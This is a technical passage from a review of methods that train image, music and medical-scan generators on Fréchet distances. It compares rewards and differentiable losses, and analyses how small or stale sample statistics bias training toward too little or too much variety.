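The right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient with $r(z)$ as the reward. If the rewards are computed from the current model's exact mean and covariance, the policy gradient points, on average, in the direction that lowers the true FID fastest.

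In practice, Erbach and colleagues have to estimate the mean and covariance. They start from 50,048 images and update a moving average with a weight of 0.001. Each update generates 1,024 images in groups of eight. The method scores them with the old averages, then adds one image from each group to the averages. It also divides each advantage by the standard deviation within its group, so a group of nearly identical images counts as much as one with large differences. Erbach and colleagues note that, because of these approximations, an update does not always lower the FID.

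The matrix $B$ is the same for every image in an update, so the method computes it only once. Each reward then takes a few multiplications, so using the full covariance adds very little computation.

### Choosing the order in which a picture takes shape

Erbach and colleagues froze an image generator, MAR-B, and used FIDgrad to train a second network that chooses which parts of the image MAR-B fills in next. MAR-B starts with an empty picture and fills in its 256 patches over 64 rounds, normally in random order. Using the second network to choose the patches lowered the FID from 4.09 to 2.78 and raised the Inception Score from 181 to 207, though distances measured with five other encoders improved far less. Letting the network also erase up to 32 patches for MAR-B to fill again lowered the FID to 2.70.

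The network receives the random noise from which MAR-B will generate each patch. When Erbach and colleagues gave the trained network unrelated noise, the FID went back to 4.09. The network therefore does more than learn a good general order, and seems to use the noise to anticipate what each patch will look like. A network trained without the noise might still learn something useful, but they did not test that on MAR-B.

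Training used 11.3 million generated images and took about 115 hours on four GPUs. It used about 30% as much computation as the original training of MAR-B, mostly to generate images and update the second network.

### One marginal effect, estimated in different ways

Subset replacement, leave-one-out and FIDgrad all estimate an image's marginal effect, the change in distance that comes from adding a little more of that image to the set. FIDgrad calculates it as a derivative. Removing one image from a set of $N$ is a small step in the opposite direction, so the leave-one-out reward is approximately

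$$r_j\approx\frac{r(z_j)}{N-1}.$$

In the four-image example, with values −1, 0, 1 and 4, the derivative formula divided by 3 gives 1.26, 1.05, 0.54 and −2.85. The leave-one-out rewards were 1.51, 1.13, 0.59 and −1.72. Both methods rank the images in the same order even in a set this small, and the differences between their values shrink as the set grows.

Two changes turn this into the reward that Baran and colleagues use. The diagonal distance keeps only the diagonal entries of $B$, each equal to $\sigma_r/\sigma_g$ for its feature. The moving average multiplies the effect by $\alpha$, because removing an image changes only the newest batch. The moving average also subtracts the batch's average effect, which makes no difference once the training method compares rewards with their mean.

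Subset replacement adds and removes 50 images at once. To first order, its reward is

$$R(g_i')\approx-\mathrm{FID}(\mathcal G)+\frac{1}{5000}\left[\sum_{z\in g_i'}r(z)-\sum_{z\in g_i}r(z)\right].$$

The FID of the unchanged reference set is the same for every subset, so subtracting the mean removes it. The first sum contains the effects of the new images, and the second adds noise from the removed ones.

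| | Subset replacement | Leave-one-out | FIDgrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Li and colleagues | Baran and colleagues | Erbach and colleagues |
| Images that share a reward | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Images behind the statistics | 5,000 | About 432 | About 256,000 |
| Age of the statistics | Up to 10 updates | Mostly 1 or 2 updates | Often hundreds of updates |
| Correlations between features | Included | Ignored | Included |
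| Generator | SiT | LlamaGen-L | MAR-B |
| FID before and after | 8.30 → 5.77 | 4.64 → 3.97 | 4.09 → 2.78 |

For the moving averages, the table gives the size of a plain average that would be equally noisy if the model stayed the same. FIDgrad has the most precise statistics, but half of their weight comes from images at least about 700 updates old. The leave-one-out statistics follow the model closely but are much noisier.

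In theory, FIDgrad assigns credit best because it gives every image its own reward and includes the correlations with little computation. However, it needs a large population because the matrix $B$ contains an inverse, which exists only if the generated features vary in every direction. This requires more images than feature dimensions. When the estimated variance in some direction is close to zero, $B$ becomes very large, and small errors in that estimate can dominate the reward. Subset replacement and the diagonal leave-one-out method compute distances directly and don't need this inverse.

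The published results cannot show which method is best because the generators, starting scores and amounts of training all differ. The methods also train different things. Erbach and colleagues trained a network that chooses an order, while the other two groups changed the generator itself.

The leave-one-out reward shrinks as the batch grows, so it is more than twice as large in a batch of 64 as in a batch of 144. This has no effect when it is the only reward, because the method divides by the standard deviation, but it matters when researchers combine it with other rewards. Baran and colleagues added it to the per-image rewards with the same weights at both batch sizes, so the distribution-level part probably counted for more in the smaller batches.

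### Sorting music clips into better and worse sets

DRAGON, the method of Bai and colleagues, does not compute a numerical reward for each output. They developed it for a diffusion model that generates music from text. Their main set-level score is the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which uses the same formula as the FID with features from an audio encoder. The method works as follows:

1. Generate two clips for each of 40 prompts, which gives two sets of 40 clips.
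2. Compute the FAD of both sets. The set with the lower distance becomes the positive set and the other becomes the negative set.
3. Go through the prompts one at a time and swap the two clips for that prompt. Keep the swap if it lowers the FAD of the positive set, and undo it otherwise.
4. Train the model to produce clips like those in the positive set and unlike those in the negative set.

Suppose a clip has one feature, with a real mean of 0 and a real standard deviation of 1, and there are only two prompts. One set has the values 2 and −1 and the other has 1 and 3. Their distances are 0.5 and 4, so the first set starts as the positive one. Swapping the first pair changes the first set to 1 and −1, which lowers its distance to 0, so the method keeps the swap. Then swapping the second pair raises the distance to 4, so the method undoes that swap.

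Each swap compares the marginal effects of two clips, but the method records only which one is better, so a clip that helps a lot gets the same label as one that barely helps. The labels can also depend on the order of the swaps, since each decision changes the set in which the next pair is compared.

In the last step, the method adds noise to a clip and has the model restore it. Training lowers the model's error on positive clips and raises it on negative ones, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. This avoids calculating how likely the model was to generate a clip, which is difficult for diffusion models.

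DRAGON works with any score for a set, including scores with no convenient derivative. Bai and colleagues also trained on the Vendi score, which measures how many clearly different items a set contains. This raised the score by 41% but distorted the music, because the score does not measure quality. Alternating the Vendi score with a reward for predicted human ratings improved both variety and ratings.

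For the FAD, they trained eight models with different encoders and reference collections. They then drew 1,000 random sets of 40 clips to compare each trained model with the original. On average across the eight models, the trained model had the lower FAD 81.5% of the time. Their listening test covered only models trained on rewards for single clips, so it included none of these eight.

The gains look smaller when Bai and colleagues compute the FAD on all 2,185 test clips. The model with the highest win rate, 99.8%, improved from 0.734 to 0.686. Another model won 73.6% of the comparisons, and its average FAD on 40 clips fell from 0.214 to 0.207, but its FAD on the full test set rose from 0.107 to 0.108. Training had lowered its score on small sets without bringing its music closer to the reference collection. This is likely because its output became less varied, with its Vendi score falling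 from 12.2 to 11.4, and less variety reduces the sample-size bias in a set of 40 clips.

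## Training through the Fréchet distance itself

Subset replacement, leave-one-out and FIDgrad all summarize an image's effect on the distance as a single number. If the encoder and the generator are differentiable, researchers can instead use the distance as a loss and backpropagate through the encoder into the generator. This also solves the credit-assignment problem, because each image gets its own derivatives.

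Suppose the generated mean $\mu_g$ and covariance come from $N$ images, one of which has the feature vector $z$. With the matrix $B$ from the FIDgrad formula, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial z}=\frac{2}{N}\left(z-T(z)\right),\qquad T(z)=\mu_r+B\,(z-\mu_g).$$

The function $T$ moves the generated Gaussian onto the real one with the smallest mean squared distance, and the loss pushes each image's features towards the point where $T$ maps them. In the earlier example with two uncorrelated features, $T$ doubles the first feature's distance from 3 and adds 1 to the second feature, so the loss pushes an image at (4, 4) towards (5, 5).

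### Early attempts with single batches

*Image Generation Via Minimizing Fréchet Distance in Discriminator Feature Space* (Doan, Manchanda and colleagues, 2020) trained a GAN's generator to minimise the Fréchet distance between one real batch and one generated batch. The features came from the GAN's own discriminator, which trained as usual. In a comparison of six GAN methods on four image collections, this method had the lowest FID on three, including 16.34 on bedrooms against 26.97 for the next best. But the feature space changes as the discriminator learns, so the generator does not train against a fixed metric.

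Later that year, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj used fixed Inception features in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*. Their main obstacle was the matrix square root, which took about 10 seconds to compute each time. A covariance matrix from 128 images has rank at most 127, so they could get the trace of the square root from the eigenvalues of a 128 × 128 matrix. This cut the time for the whole FID from about 12 seconds to 0.23 seconds.

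Mathiasen and Hvilshøj added the FID of each 128-image batch to the ordinary GAN loss. On CIFAR-10, the FID of a generator called SNGAN improved from 21.81 to 11.48. But when they removed the discriminator early in training, the images developed unrealistic artefacts. They suspect that the discriminator had learned to detect and penalise such artefacts.

They also trained BigGAN on the FID alone. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak, and a dog without a head gained a head, but some dogs ended up with two heads. The mean features may reflect how often heads appear but not whether each dog has exactly one.

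A single batch also gives a distorted gradient. In the isotropic example, a sample of 128 images varies in only 127 directions, with a variance of about 16 in each. Even a perfect generator appears to have about four times the correct standard deviation in those directions, so $T(z)$ lies only about a quarter as far from the batch average as $z$ does. The loss therefore pulls the images together even though they already vary by the right amount. The pull should be weaker with real features, whose variances are less even.

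The early GANs improved anyway, probably because they had large errors to correct and a discriminator to limit the damage. Yang and colleagues started from a much better generator, and its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84 when they trained it on single batches of 1,024 images.

### FD-loss, line by line

Yang and colleagues' method, FD-loss, estimates the statistics of generated images from a large population but sends gradients only through the newest batch. It is a post-training method, so it starts from a generator that already works.

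Before the first update, they compute the mean and covariance of the real features. They also generate 50,000 images with the starting model to initialise two moving averages. One holds the mean feature vector $\mu$, and the other holds the second moment $M$, the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over feature vectors $\phi$. Each update then works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of 1,024 images from random noise.
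2. Pass the images through the frozen encoder and gather the features from all GPUs.
3. Compute the batch's mean $\mu_b$ and second moment $M_b$.
4. Mix them into the moving averages with a decay rate of $\beta=0.999$.
5. Calculate the covariance from the new averages.
6. Compute the Fréchet distance to the stored real statistics and normalise it.
7. Differentiate the result, treating the old averages as constants, and update the generator.
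8. Store the new averages as constants for the next update.

Steps 4 and 5 use the formulas

$$\mu=\beta\mu_{\text{old}}+(1-\beta)\mu_b,\qquad M=\beta M_{\text{old}}+(1-\beta)M_b,\qquad \Sigma=M-\mu\mu^\top .$$

The method averages the batches' second moments because averaging their covariances would lose the differences between the batch means. Suppose a single feature equals −1 throughout one batch and +1 throughout another. Each batch has a variance of 0, but the two together have a variance of 1. Both second moments are 1 and the overall mean is 0, so subtracting the squared mean from the average second moment gives the correct variance of 1.

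For a batch of $n$ images, the derivative becomes

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial z}=\frac{2(1-\beta)}{n}\left(z-T(z)\right).$$

The function $T$ now comes from the whole population, so the batch determines only which images contribute to the update, not where their features should move. The factor $1-\beta$ makes the raw gradient a thousand times smaller, but this has little effect because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by its typical recent size.

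Another version keeps a queue of features from recent images. Each update adds the newest batch, removes the oldest features and computes the statistics from the whole queue. A queue of 50,000 Inception vectors takes about 410 megabytes at standard precision, compared with 17 megabytes for the moving averages. Both versions worked, but Yang and colleagues preferred the moving averages, which were simpler and gave slightly better scores.

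The normalised loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\mathrm{FD}}{\mathrm{sg}(\mathrm{FD})+c},\qquad c=0.01,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that differentiation treats the value as a constant. The loss itself stays close to 1 unless the distance is very small, so it doesn't show whether training is making progress. Its gradient measures relative change: lowering a distance from 100 to 99 counts about as much as lowering one from 1 to 0.99. This allows researchers to add losses from several encoders despite the different scales of the raw distances.

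FD-loss needs no real images during training because the formula uses only their mean and covariance, which do not depend on the generator. For Inception, these are about 2.1 million distinct numbers. A GAN's discriminator, by contrast, needs a continuing supply of real images.

The stored statistics also contain no class labels, so the loss does not measure whether an image generated for "beagle" shows a beagle. For that, the method relies on what the starting model has already learned about the classes.

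### Results on ImageNet

The table covers the largest model from each of three families after 100 epochs (about 128 million generated images) of training on Inception features. pMF and iMF already produced an image in one pass through the network. JiT normally refines each image over 50 steps, which take 200 passes. After training, all three used one pass.

| Generator | Passes before | FID before | FID after | FDr6 before | FDr6 after |
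|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | 1 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 |
| iMF-XL | 1 | 1.82 | 0.72 | 8.39 | 6.01 |
| JiT-H | 200 | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

Yang and colleagues turn a multi-step model into a one-step model by running it once on pure noise and using its first estimate of the clean image as the output. Before training with FD-loss, this works very badly, because the model learned to make that estimate only as the start of a longer process. The smaller JiT-L had an FID of 291.59 when used this way. After 50 epochs of FD-loss on Inception features, its one-step FID was 0.77, compared with 2.59 for the original 50-step model.

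Earlier methods for this conversion often train the fast model to imitate a slow teacher model or to fool a discriminator, but FD-loss needs neither. It constrains only what the pictures are like as a group, not which picture comes from which noise.

An FID of 0.72 is probably close to the lowest possible with 50,000 images. Chen and colleagues measured an average sample-size bias of 0.63 with that many images, so most of the 0.72 may be bias. This would also explain why the nine models that Yang and colleagues trained on Inception features for 100 epochs all ended between 0.72 and 0.79, even though they differed greatly in size.

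FID alone is weak evidence here because the models were trained on it. One-step JiT-L had a worse FDr6 than the 50-step original (12.86 against 10.73). Training on a mixture of SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features instead gave an FID of 0.85 and an FDr6 of 3.29. In Yang and colleagues' human comparison, participants preferred models trained on this mixture to the original models in all three families. The comparison did not include the models with an FID of 0.72.

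They also converted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model with 2.5 billion parameters, from 56 passes to one. A version trained on statistics from three million photographs tended towards photographic images, and one trained on statistics from 60,000 stylised pictures tended towards illustrations, so the stored statistics influenced the style as well as the quality. For this model they give only example pictures, without scores.

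### Medical images

Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, applied FD-loss to diffusion models that produce scans from a map of organs and tumours. They kept a queue of 5,000 images. Each update sent gradients through all 25 generation steps of 16 new images and refreshed the queue with another 32 images that carried no gradients.

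Their main test, which did not use a Fréchet distance, was whether the synthetic scans helped train networks to outline tumours in real patients' scans. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, rose from 46.9% to 52.3% on one collection of liver scans and from 60.9% to 64.5% on another. On brain scans it rose by one to two points, but ordinary augmentation, such as rotating and stretching real scans, gave slightly higher scores.

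The results depended heavily on the encoder. With Inception features, FD-loss lowered the tumour scores on the liver collections below those of the original generator, to 44.5% and 55.8%. The best results came from MedDINOv3, an encoder trained on abdominal scans. Marshall and colleagues report the best of four encoders as their main result, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. On the first liver collection, using only the means gave 27.3% and using only the covariances gave 41.7%, compared with 52.3% for the full distance.

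### Discrete autoregressive generators

Autoregressive generators choose discrete codes, and such a choice has no useful derivative. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works around this in two passes. The model first generates codes normally, without gradients, then processes those codes again to compute new probabilities for every position. The decoder, the network that turns codes into pixels, receives the most probable code at each position. A straight-through estimator then computes the gradient as if the decoder had received an average of all codes, weighted by their probabilities.

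Across eight models, the FID fell by 41.4% on average and FDr6 by 52.0%, although the training loss also used three of the six encoders in FDr6. The lowest FID was 1.43, down from 2.42.

The second pass must use the model's own codes. When Zhang and colleagues used codes from real photographs in a short test, one model's FID rose from 3.32 to 43.07. With the model's own codes, the FID fell to 3.14. The rise probably occurred because the loss was correcting images built from real photographs' codes, which the model doesn't have when it generates by itself.

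The gradient is only approximate. The straight-through estimator is biased, and the method ignores how an early code affects the choice of later ones.

### Training only the decoder

Many generators produce compressed codes, called latents, which a decoder turns into pixels. The decoder learns from the latents of real images but receives generated latents when the model is in use. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch by freezing the generator, producing a pool of latents once and training only the decoder with FD-loss.

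One epoch lowered FDr6 by between 34.0% and 59.6% on 11 models. On models whose generators had already trained with FD-loss, it lowered FDr6 by a further 10.2% to 57.2%. In this second group, the distances on two held-out encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, improved for every model, but the distance on the third, ConvNeXt, got worse for nine of the 11.

Training the decoder took 3 to 8 hours on one H100 GPU. For iMF-XL, Fang and colleagues compare 4.5 hours for training the decoder with 1,489 hours for training the generator, a factor of 329. Most of that difference comes from the number of epochs, 100 for the generator and one for the decoder. Per epoch, training the generator takes about three times as long. The full 100 epochs of generator training also gave a better FDr6, 2.46 compared with 5.03 for training the decoder alone.

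The adapted decoders became worse at reconstructing real images from their latents. This matters little for generation but makes them less suitable for editing or compressing existing images.

### Restoring damaged images

A restoration model has to recover a particular picture, so matching the overall statistics of sharp images is not enough. In *An Efficient Training Paradigm for Image Restoration via Improved Fréchet Loss*, Jie, Shi and colleagues (2026) keep one moving average for the features of restored images and another for those of their sharp originals, then compare the two. They also compute the distance on features of small patches, because most restoration errors are in fine texture. The training objective includes ordinary losses that compare each restored image with its original. Unlike the basic method, this version needs real images at every update.

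### Loss and reward compared

With accurate statistics, the loss and the FIDgrad reward both estimate the direction in weight space that lowers the distance fastest, but the loss provides more information per image. In the two-feature example, the image at (4, 4) gets a FIDgrad reward of 0, so it contributes nothing to the policy gradient, but the loss still pushes it towards (5, 5). Training with the reward can find that direction only if the model happens to produce other images that score better or worse.

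The closest comparison between the two approaches is on LlamaGen-L. Baran and colleagues' leave-one-out reward lowered its FID from 4.64 to 3.97 with at most 86,400 generated images, while Zhang and colleagues' loss lowered it from 4.41 to 1.45 with 1.6 million. The loss lowered FID much more, but it used at least 18 times as many images and two additional encoders, so these results do not show which approach is more efficient.

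Using the Fréchet distance as a loss requires the encoder's weights and a differentiable path from the generator's weights to the pixels. Using it as a reward requires only a score and the probabilities of the model's choices, so it can train autoregressive models without a straight-through estimator.

A loss also needs more memory than a policy gradient, because differentiation must store or recompute the intermediate results of the encoder and every generation step. Marshall and colleagues could send gradients through only 16 images at a time on a large GPU, whereas Yang and colleagues used one-step generators and spread batches of 1,024 over several GPUs. A policy gradient can process the generation steps one at a time and doesn't need to differentiate the encoder.

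The same derivatives make the encoder easier to exploit with a loss than with a reward. Attackers use derivatives with respect to pixels to construct adversarial examples, and FD-loss computes these derivatives at every update. A reward can only make images more likely if the model already produces them occasionally. *AdvFD* (2026) introduced the term Fréchet hacking for generators that over-optimise the statistics of fixed encoders while improving much more slowly on held-out encoders.

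The published numbers are consistent with this difference but do not prove it. When Yang and colleagues trained the small model pMF-B with FD-loss on Inception features, its FID fell by 76% and its DINOv2 distance by 26%. Li and colleagues' subset-replacement reward lowered SiT's FID by 30% and its DINOv2 distance by 28%. However, the two experiments used different generators with different starting scores, and Erbach and colleagues' reward also improved FID far more than it improved distances on other encoders.

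## What small and stale samples do to training

Training on a Fréchet distance requires the mean and covariance of the features of the current generator's images, and the generator changes with every update. Statistics from the newest batch are up to date but come from few images. Adding older images reduces the sampling error, but they come from earlier versions of the generator. Either problem can lead training towards the wrong target.

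### A constant bias cancels

Suppose sample-size bias adds 3 to every FID in a comparison. Three sets with true FIDs of 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4 then get rewards of −11.0, −11.2 and −11.4. The average reward also drops by 3, so each set's distance from the average and the standard deviation stay the same, and GRPO computes the same advantages as it would without the bias. Adding a constant to a plain loss doesn't affect training either, because the constant's gradient is zero.

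The bias can matter in FD-loss, which divides each encoder's distance by its own current value. If the true distance is 1 and the bias is 1, the gradient is half as large as it should be. With one encoder, the optimiser largely makes up for this. With several, training gives too little weight to any encoder whose bias is large compared with its true distance. Zhang and colleagues average the raw distances and then divide the average by its own value, so a constant bias changes only the overall size of the gradient. But they point out that equal coefficients then don't give the encoders equal influence.

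### A bias that depends on the generator moves the optimum

The FID's sample-size bias is not constant, because it depends on the generator's own covariance. If $F(\theta)$ is the true distance for a generator with weights $\theta$, and $a(\theta)/n$ is the leading bias with $n$ images, the average gradient is

$$\nabla F(\theta)+\frac{1}{n}\nabla a(\theta).$$

Subtracting the group average removes the level of the bias but not its gradient. In subset replacement, for example, the effect of 50 new images on the bias remains, and the useful part of the reward also comes from only 50 new images.

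*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) derives a simpler case for world models, which predict how a scene changes after an action. Its training objective squares the average of a discrepancy $d$ between predicted and recorded futures. If a batch of $N$ independent examples supplies that average, the expected result is

$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i\right)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb E[d]\right)^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{N}.$$

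Part of the variance comes from the variety of the model's own predictions, so the model can lower the loss by predicting less varied futures. This pushes it towards mode collapse, most strongly when the batch is small. To fix this, the paper leaves out the product of each discrepancy with itself, as the unbiased MMD estimator does. This removes the penalty on variance, although the paper notes that it does not guarantee varied output.

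A bias of this kind works like an unintended extra reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for image generators, warns that simply adding a deliberate bonus for variety within a group can change which policy is optimal. The bias in a plug-in FID has the opposite sign to that bonus and usually favours too little variety.

### How far the optimum moves

The isotropic example shows how large this effect can be. The calculation is an idealised illustration, not a published experiment. Let the real features be 2,048 independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator gets everything right except possibly the standard deviation, which is $s$. Its true FID is $d(1-s)^2$, with $d=2{,}048$, so the best value is $s=1$. The average plug-in FID from $n$ images is

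$$d\left[1+s^2\left(1+\frac1n\right)-2s\,t_n\right],\qquad t_n=\frac1d\,\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{tr}\left(S^{1/2}\right)\right],$$

where $S$ is the sample covariance of $n$ vectors with the correct spread. The number $t_n$ is the average square root of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues themselves average 1, but the square root is concave, so $t_n$ is less than 1. The score is lowest at

$$s=\frac{t_n}{1+1/n}\approx 1-\frac{d}{8n}\quad\text{for large } n.$$

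For smaller samples, $t_n$ follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes how the eigenvalues of a large sample covariance matrix spread out. The table compares a perfect generator with the one with the lowest average score.

| Images | Best-scoring $s$ | Its average score | Perfect generator's average score | True FID of the best-scoring generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17 | 1,986 | 3,412 | 1,404 |
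| 1,024 | 0.66 | 1,159 | 1,397 | 239 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 217 | 223 | 6.1 |
| 50,000 | 0.995 | 21.07 | 21.12 | 0.05 |

With 50,000 images, the bias is large but nearly harmless in training, because it shifts the standard deviation by only half a percent. With 1,024 images, the best-scoring generator has less than half the correct variance. With 64 images, the best score is barely better than the 2,048 that a generator gets by repeating one average image.

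A biased loss can still improve a poor generator. With batches of 1,024, a generator that starts at $s=0.3$ improves until it reaches $s=0.66$, while a perfect one deteriorates to the same point. This may partly explain why single-batch training improved early GANs but not Yang and colleagues' much better generator.

The effect should be weaker for real features. If the generator can only change its overall spread, the optimum shifts by about half of the covariance bias divided by the total variance. With eigenvalues that fall as $1/i$, the shift at 50,000 images is about 0.2% instead of 0.5%.

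A real generator can change its spread separately in each direction. If direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, the best-scoring standard deviation there is too small by a fraction of roughly

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_j\left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\right)^2 .$$

With $1/i$ eigenvalues and 50,000 images, this is about 1% in the lowest-variance direction and almost zero in the highest-variance direction. A small sample therefore discourages variety most strongly in the directions where real images vary least.

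### Statistics that leave the image out

Sampling error can also favour too much variety. In FIDgrad, Erbach and colleagues score each batch before adding its images to the moving average. The reward uses the matrix $B$, which in the isotropic example is the inverse square root of the generator's estimated covariance. The inverse square root is convex, so errors in the estimate raise its average. If a feature's true variance is 1 but the estimate is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the inverse square root averages 1.115 instead of 1. On average, the reward for images far from the mean is then too high.

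In the isotropic example, the average of $B$ for a perfect generator is about

$$1+\frac{3d}{8n}$$

times the identity matrix. On average, the reward then favours more spread until the generator's standard deviation reaches this value. The result is about 1.016 with 50,000 images. With 5,000 it is 1.21, somewhat more than the leading formula gives. The moving average of Erbach and colleagues is about as precise as a sample of 256,000 images, for which the excess is only 0.3%.

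The two calculations differ because an image affects the statistics that include it. In 2,048 dimensions, a typical feature vector has a squared length of about 2,048. Even with a small weight $w$, it raises the estimated variance along its own direction by about $wd$, which reduces the outward push on that image by about $wd/2$. In a sample of $n$ images the weight is $1/n$, and the combined effect is

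$$\frac{3d}{8n}-\frac{d}{2n}=-\frac{d}{8n},$$

which is the same shrinkage as before. FD-loss includes the newest batch in its moving average, so its sampling error favours too little variety. At the usual settings the effect is below 0.1% in the isotropic example.

When the estimated variance in a direction is zero, the inverse in $B$ does not exist, so Erbach and colleagues use a pseudoinverse, which sets $B$ to zero in that direction. This prevents infinite rewards, but it also makes the reward penalise images that add variety where the generator appears to have none. The problem should rarely matter with their initial sample of 50,048 images, but it would affect most of the feature space with a single batch of 128.

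### Ignoring correlations reduces the bias

The diagonal distance of Baran and colleagues has a far smaller bias than the full one. For Gaussian features, sampling error adds $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$ through the means and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/(2n)$ through the standard deviations. The total bias is

$$\frac{1.5\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

with no contribution from the two million pairs of features.

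The moving average has an effective sample size of 432 images. In the isotropic example, a sample of that size gives a perfect generator a diagonal distance of about 7 and a full Fréchet distance of about 2,270. The generator standard deviation that scores best is 0.997 under the diagonal distance and 0.45 under the full one.

The diagonal distance ignores correlations between features, which can hide a serious fault. Suppose a generator draws one Gaussian number per image and uses it for all 2,048 features. Every feature has the right mean and variance, so the diagonal distance is zero. The full distance is about 4,005, nearly twice that of a generator that repeats one average image.

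Baran and colleagues argue against using a single batch because its statistics depend too much on which images are in it. They add that single-batch scores can be too sensitive to outliers and fail to detect collapse across batches. They illustrate their own method with points in a plane, where the trained model learns to match a line without collapsing, but they include no single-batch version for comparison.

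The image experiments are consistent with a small effect on variety. With all three rewards, two measures of how much images within a class differ did not change when LlamaGen-L was trained. But recall fell from 0.61 to 0.54 for the smaller LlamaGen-B. The runs also used per-image rewards, which tend to reduce variety, and a bonus for randomness, which tends to preserve it, so the results don't isolate the effect of the diagonal distance.

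### The effective size of a moving average

A moving average with decay rate $\beta$ gives the newest batch a weight of $1-\beta$, the previous one $(1-\beta)\beta$, the one before that $(1-\beta)\beta^2$, and so on. The variance of a weighted average depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is

$$(1-\beta)^2\left(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots\right)=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

With $B$ independent images per batch, the moving average is therefore as precise as a plain average over

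$$n_{\text{eff}}=B\,\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}$$

images. For FD-loss, with batches of 1,024 and $\beta=0.999$, this is about two million. The formula assumes that the generator stays the same and that the starting statistics no longer matter.

It also assumes that the images are independent. In FIDgrad, the eight images in a group share the same class and starting noise and are probably alike, so counting all of them would overstate the sample size. Adding only one image per group to the moving average avoids this.

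Precise statistics can still describe the current generator poorly. The average age of the images in a moving average is $\beta/(1-\beta)$ updates, or 999 updates for $\beta=0.999$. The average age in a queue of $N$ images is about $N/(2B)$ updates. A moving average and a queue with the same effective size have almost the same average age.

### Tests of the population size

Yang and colleagues tested both versions of FD-loss on pMF-B, a small one-step generator. Every run lasted 50 epochs, or about 62,500 updates, and computed the loss from Inception features alone. The first table shows the results for queues of different lengths.

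| Queue | Average age in updates | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| None (newest batch only) | 0 | 3.84 | 17.06 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.05 | 11.89 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.93 | 11.71 |
| 50,000 | 24 | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| 100,000 | 48 | 0.93 | 11.15 |
| 500,000 | 244 | 1.22 | 17.67 |

The next table shows the moving average. The effective sizes come from the formula above.

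| Decay rate $\beta$ | Effective sample size | Average age in updates | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (newest batch only) | 1,024 | 0 | 3.84 | 17.06 |
| 0.9 | 19,456 | 9 | 0.98 | 11.19 |
| 0.99 | 203,776 | 99 | 0.84 | 10.74 |
| 0.999 | 2,046,976 | 999 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| 0.9999 | 20,478,976 | 9,999 | 0.98 | 11.63 |

Using only the newest batch made the generator worse on all six encoders and roughly doubled its ConvNeXt distance. The isotropic calculation predicts a harmful loss of variety at this batch size, but Yang and colleagues do not report recall or any other direct measure of variety for this run. Noise in single-batch gradients could also explain the decline.

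In longer runs with $\beta=0.999$, pMF-B's recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67 after 100 epochs, while its precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Real validation photographs have a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.75. This agrees with the prediction that a large population should cause almost no loss of variety, but the same measurements are missing for small populations, so the prediction is only partly tested.

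Even a queue of 5,000 images, about five batches, removed most of the harm. In the isotropic example, the best-scoring spread with 5,000 images is still 5% too small, and the bias is above 200. The final FID of 1.05 suggests that the distortion is much weaker with real Inception features, as would be expected from their uneven variances.

The differences near the optimum are too small to identify a best setting. The FIDs for $\beta=0.99$ and $\beta=0.999$ differ by 0.03, which is less than the standard deviation Chong and Forsyth found when they repeatedly evaluated other generators. FDr6 is slightly better at 0.99. Yang and colleagues also appear to have run training only once for each setting. The tests support a wide range of decay rates, roughly 0.9 to 0.999, more strongly than the value they chose.

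With the largest queue, FID was still much better than before training, but FDr6 was worse. The ratios for MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP rose the most, by 29% to 46%, while ConvNeXt's rose slightly and DINOv2's fell slightly. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to stale features and see the disagreement between FID and FDr6 as an early sign that FID alone can mislead.

FID and FDr6 may also disagree for reasons other than stale statistics. Training the small multi-step model JiT-B on Inception features with $\beta=0.999$ lowered its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised its FDr6 from 15.65 to 22.48. However, that run also converted the model to one-step generation, which is harder than improving a model that already works in one step. For pMF-B, all queues from 5,000 to 100,000 images improved FDr6, so the queue's length contributed to the poor result at 500,000.

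### How old statistics push too far

In FD-loss, the target for an image is $T(z)=\mu_r+B(z-\mu_g)$, where $\mu_g$ is the mean in the stored statistics. Suppose the stored covariance is correct, so that $B$ is the identity matrix. The difference between an image's features and their target is then

$$z-T(z)=\mu_g-\mu_r .$$

This expression does not contain the generator's current mean. Suppose a feature has a real mean of 0, and training has moved the generator's mean from 1 to 0 while the stored mean is still 0.5. The generator's mean is now correct, but the loss keeps pushing the feature's value down in new images until the stored mean catches up, and by then the generator's mean is below 0.

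The same happens with variety. If the generator's standard deviation has risen from 0.6 to the correct value of 1, but the stored value is 0.8, then $B$ is 1.25 and the loss pushes the images a further 25% away from the mean. Stale statistics can therefore cause too much or too little variety, depending on how the generator has recently changed, whereas sampling error in FD-loss tends to cause too little.

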